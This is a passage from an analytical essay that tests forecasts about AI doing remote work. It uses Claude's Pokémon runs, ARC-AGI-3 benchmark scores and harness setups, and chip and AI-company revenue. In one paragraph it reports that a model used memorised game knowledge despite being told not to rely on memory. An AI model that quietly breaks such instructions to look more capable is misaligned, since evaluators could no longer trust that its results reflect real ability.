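| Opus 4.5 | A mansion with switches and barriers, for 112,000 steps | It couldn't work out what the switches did, and wrote its mistakes into its notes |
| Opus 4.6 | The last cave, for months | It failed to push boulders onto floor switches |
| Opus 4.7 | None that stopped it | It finished the game in May 2026 |

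The post attributes Opus 4.6's failure to poor vision. A commenter who had watched the run disagreed and said the model often noticed the odd-looking tile but dismissed it as decoration. The model had once written down what a switch looked like, which helped with later puzzles, but it then deleted the note while tidying its memory. An analyst who deleted the director's definition of a donor would have a similar problem.

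The developer gave Opus 4.7 some new help by letting it zoom in on the screen, save screenshots and press more buttons per step. He had also removed some old help over time, including a second copy of Claude that reviewed the first one's actions. The post calls the improvement over Opus 4.6 incremental. The new model was good at noticing that it was stuck, but it sometimes abandoned puzzles it could have solved.

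Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5* then reported that Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Red, with a minimal harness that showed it only the screen. To check this, qingze built a similar harness in about 800 lines of code. Fable 5 won the first badge after 1,785 turns, which cost $65.40. In an earlier run, a small model wrote in its notes that no direction of movement worked, then relied on that note instead of the screen for more than 1,800 turns.

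The result looked less impressive when qingze read Fable 5's reasoning. The model correctly named the Pokémon its rival would choose before he chose it. It also wrote down the details of an errand 141 turns before the game assigned it, although it had been instructed not to rely on memory.

The completed games therefore answer Erdil's complaint that Claude knew how to get through Pokémon but couldn't do it. But they are weak evidence about games with no walkthrough. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, had also beaten FireRed by the time it scored poorly on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says this result puzzled the company.

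### Games with no instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation launched those games, called ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. An agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of permitted actions. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues) explains that nobody tells the agent what the squares represent, what the rules are or how to win. It has to try things, guess the rules and revise its guesses.

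The score depends on how many actions the agent needs. For each level, the foundation used as its baseline the median number of actions among people who completed it on first seeing the game. An agent gets 100% only if it completes every level of every game in no more actions than the baseline. About 500 members of the public took part, and people could solve all the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that they attempted about nine games in each 90-minute session.

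When the test came out, every leading model scored below 1%, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported. Scores then rose very quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.5% | |
| Early July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| Late July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
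| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The late July figure is from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gave Fable 5.2's standard score as 79%, and Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) gave it as 81.2% the following month. Fable 5.2's higher score is from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't name the setup, but the score is so far above the standard one that it almost certainly came from the adapted setup.

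The two setups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard one, it carries forward only the notes it writes. In the adapted one, the harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from earlier moves and condenses long conversations. With these additions, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than it scored on the standard setup at maximum effort, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

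Much of what looked like poor agency on these games was therefore poor memory. This bears on Erdil's disagreement with Barnett, because Erdil expected models to keep acting foolishly even after developers had fixed coherence. On ARC-AGI-3, recent models mostly didn't. Better memory explains only part of the improvement, though, because the best score on the standard setup also rose from 0.5% to about 80% in eight months.

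GPT-6 Astra also learned efficiently, using fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels with the adapted setup. Once a leading model understood how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI to need much more exploration than people, even on games it could eventually solve. Astra took notes in a shorthand it invented, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next.

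Smaller systems have improved too. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) ran an open model on a single graphics processor with no internet connection, and it scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. The agent tested its guesses in short bursts of actions and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs. Its weights did not change, so it learned each game only through those files and its context window.

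### Whether the games pass Erdil's test

The case for saying yes is strong. Erdil wanted a clear, rapid trend, and the best score rose from almost zero to the maximum in eight months. He also wanted games whose walkthroughs the models couldn't have read, and the foundation keeps the games it uses for official scores private. The models also had to work out the goal themselves, which is the first thing the analyst has to do on the donor report.

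The strongest reason for saying no is that the games are short. A person spends about ten minutes on one, while a game like FireRed takes about 25 hours, which gives a model that forgets or misreads something far more time to go wrong. Models have now finished a long game they knew and mastered short, unfamiliar ones. Erdil's more demanding example, a Pokémon game that a model had to work out for itself, is both long and unfamiliar.

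The games are also more clearly defined than real work. ARC Prize notes that their rules and goals are fixed and closed-ended, that they don't represent the complexity of the real world, and that a perfect score doesn't prove AGI. At work, the goal can change partway through, as it does when the charity's director redefines success on day six. Developers can also practise on 25 public games in the same style as the hidden ones, so some of the rise in scores may reflect skill at this kind of puzzle.

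ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* nevertheless argued that the games make the same demands as real tasks: novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation. If those were the main obstacles to remote work, a model that mastered the games should have become much better at jobs. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the games in September, but it still failed most of the Remote Labor Index's projects and fell short on Epoch AI's own office tasks. It also needed other skills, such as using design software and questioning its own results.

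Erdil expected critics to keep finding new puzzles that defeated models but were no harder for people than the old ones. ARC-AGI-4, which the foundation plans to launch in early 2027, fits only the first half of that prediction. According to Faisal, it will test whether AI can come up with new ideas, which most people find much harder than a ten-minute game.

On balance, the results meet Erdil's condition about unfamiliar games but don't resolve his doubt about long ones. They should still shorten his forecast, since he said this kind of progress would influence him more than revenue growth would.

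### A revenue target for remote work

Erdil's argument from revenue tries to put a date on automation without judging how clever the models are. Once AI does all remote work, he reasons, customers should be paying about as much for it as employers now pay remote workers. In his April 2025 essay, Erdil estimated that amount in three steps:

1. Workers receive about 60% of US economic output, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of US wages. That makes about $7.4 trillion a year.
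2. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so multiplying by four gives roughly $30 trillion.
3. Most other countries have a smaller share of such jobs, so he reduced the total to $20 trillion.

He compared this with the revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Nvidia reports its sales every quarter, and its customers include large technology firms as well as AI developers. If its revenue kept growing exponentially, it would reach $20 trillion in 7 to 8 years.

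Erdil expected growth to slow well before then. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion, but its growth rate fell tenfold after the dotcom boom. Adjusted for inflation, revenue had doubled at most twice more by 2025. Nvidia's growth rate was already falling, because its annualised revenue (four times the latest quarter's) had risen by a fairly steady $20 billion each quarter since early 2023.

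That gave him three possible curves, which we can write in the same form. If the growth rate starts at *g*, then after revenue has doubled *n* times it is:

growth rate = *g* × *k*^*n*

Revenue grows exponentially when *k* is 1 and linearly when *k* is 0.5, because each doubling then halves the growth rate. Erdil thought about 0.7 was most plausible. He said the exact figure would change the date but not his conclusion, because any real slowdown would put full automation decades away.

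### Actual sales against the three curves

The table starts from Nvidia's revenue in the quarter that ended in January 2025, which was $39.3 billion, or $157 billion annualised. The exponential and slowing curves both begin at a rate that would double revenue in 13 months, which reproduces Erdil's figure of 7 to 8 years. The linear curve adds $20 billion a quarter.

| Curve | October 2026 | October 2028 | Reaches $20 trillion |
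|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | $480 billion | $1.7 trillion | 2032 |
| Slowing by 30% per doubling | $380 billion | $750 billion | 2050s |
| Linear | $297 billion | $457 billion | 2270s |
| Actual | $463 billion | | |

The actual figure is about $463 billion, four times the quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion that Xinhua reported in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026). It is close to the exponential curve and already above the level the linear curve reaches two years later. Growth hasn't slowed steadily either. Nvidia's revenue grew at about 64% a year over the first nine months of this period and by 103% over the next twelve.

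Revenue has to double about 5.4 more times to grow from $463 billion to $20 trillion. At the latest rate, that would take a little over five years, until early 2032, so the exponential forecast is on schedule. If growth instead starts to slow now, by 30% per doubling, revenue would reach $20 trillion in the early 2040s. That is close to Erdil's date of around 2045, so he could keep his forecast despite the sales since 2025 by assuming that the slowdown is starting later than he expected.

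It is too early to say he is wrong about the slowdown. His preferred curve is only about a fifth below the exponential one in October 2026, and a single strong year can close that gap. By October 2028, his curve will be less than half as high as the exponential one. A late slowdown would also fit the internet comparison. Internet companies had $800 billion in revenue when their growth collapsed, and Nvidia would reach that level in the summer of 2027 at its present pace.

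### Why chip sales don't measure work

Companies buy chips for work they expect AI to do later. They might use the chips to train a model that never sells, or leave them idle if customers don't arrive, so Nvidia's revenue can rise very quickly while the amount of paid work AI does barely grows. Revenue could also fall while AI did more paid work, if companies had enough chips and stopped adding more.

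Anthropic had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion. At that rate, it would take about 13 years to earn what it has promised to spend, so it is relying on years of further growth.

The $20 trillion target is also an imperfect measure of full automation. If AI did every remote job for a tenth of the present wage, customers would pay only $2 trillion a year. At the latest growth rate, Nvidia's revenue would reach that in late 2028, after just over two more doublings. Falling prices could therefore allow full automation long before revenue reached Erdil's threshold. Nvidia could also reach $20 trillion without full automation if companies overinvested or used the chips for robots and scientific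 research. The target's exact size matters much less than these problems, since using Erdil's unadjusted $30 trillion would add only about seven months to the exponential forecast.

One way around them is to measure the revenue each chip brings in. Erdil wrote that his figure of about $10,000 a year per H100 had stayed fairly constant since ChatGPT appeared, although the models had become far more capable. He expected no dramatic increase before AI had automated much of the economy.

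The figures for 2026 seem to support him. Benjamin Todd calculated in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July. That is less than $7,000 for each of the more than 15 million H100 equivalents that existed at the start of the year. Adding other companies' AI revenue would raise this figure, and counting the chips installed since then would lower it. Revenue seems to have grown mainly because companies installed more chips, and they can't keep multiplying their spending on chips for long.

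### What the leading AI companies earn

AI developers' revenue is a better measure of useful work, because customers can stop paying if a model doesn't help them. Erdil's expectations for revenue were much too low. In the November 2023 dialogue, he suggested that leading AI companies might have revenue of $30 billion or $100 billion a year in ten years. By the 2025 podcast with Barnett, he expected $100 billion in 2028 or 2029, and no longer found OpenAI's internal forecast of $100 billion by 2029 implausible.

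Anthropic was earning at a rate of $68 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, and it and OpenAI together had passed $100 billion less than three years after the dialogue. Todd found that superforecasters, people with an excellent record on other questions, had also guessed too low, expecting the two companies to reach $90 billion at the end of 2026. AI experts did better on his wider set of questions but still expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

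Erdil had told Barnett that his own mistake about revenue was probably the most informative thing he had learned over the previous year, and that revenue was a more objective measure than progress in mathematics. The error has since grown, so the same reasoning should move his forecast earlier again. But the error doesn't suggest that AI remote workers will arrive within a year or two, because the $100 billion is 0.5% of his $20 trillion, and much of it pays for chatbots and coding help that people use while doing their own jobs.

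Anthropic's growth has also begun to slow. Its revenue rose by 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and by 47% in the third. At 47% a quarter, revenue would still increase almost fivefold in a year, far faster than Nvidia's growth. But a few more slowdowns of that size would bring Anthropic's growth in line with what Erdil expected.
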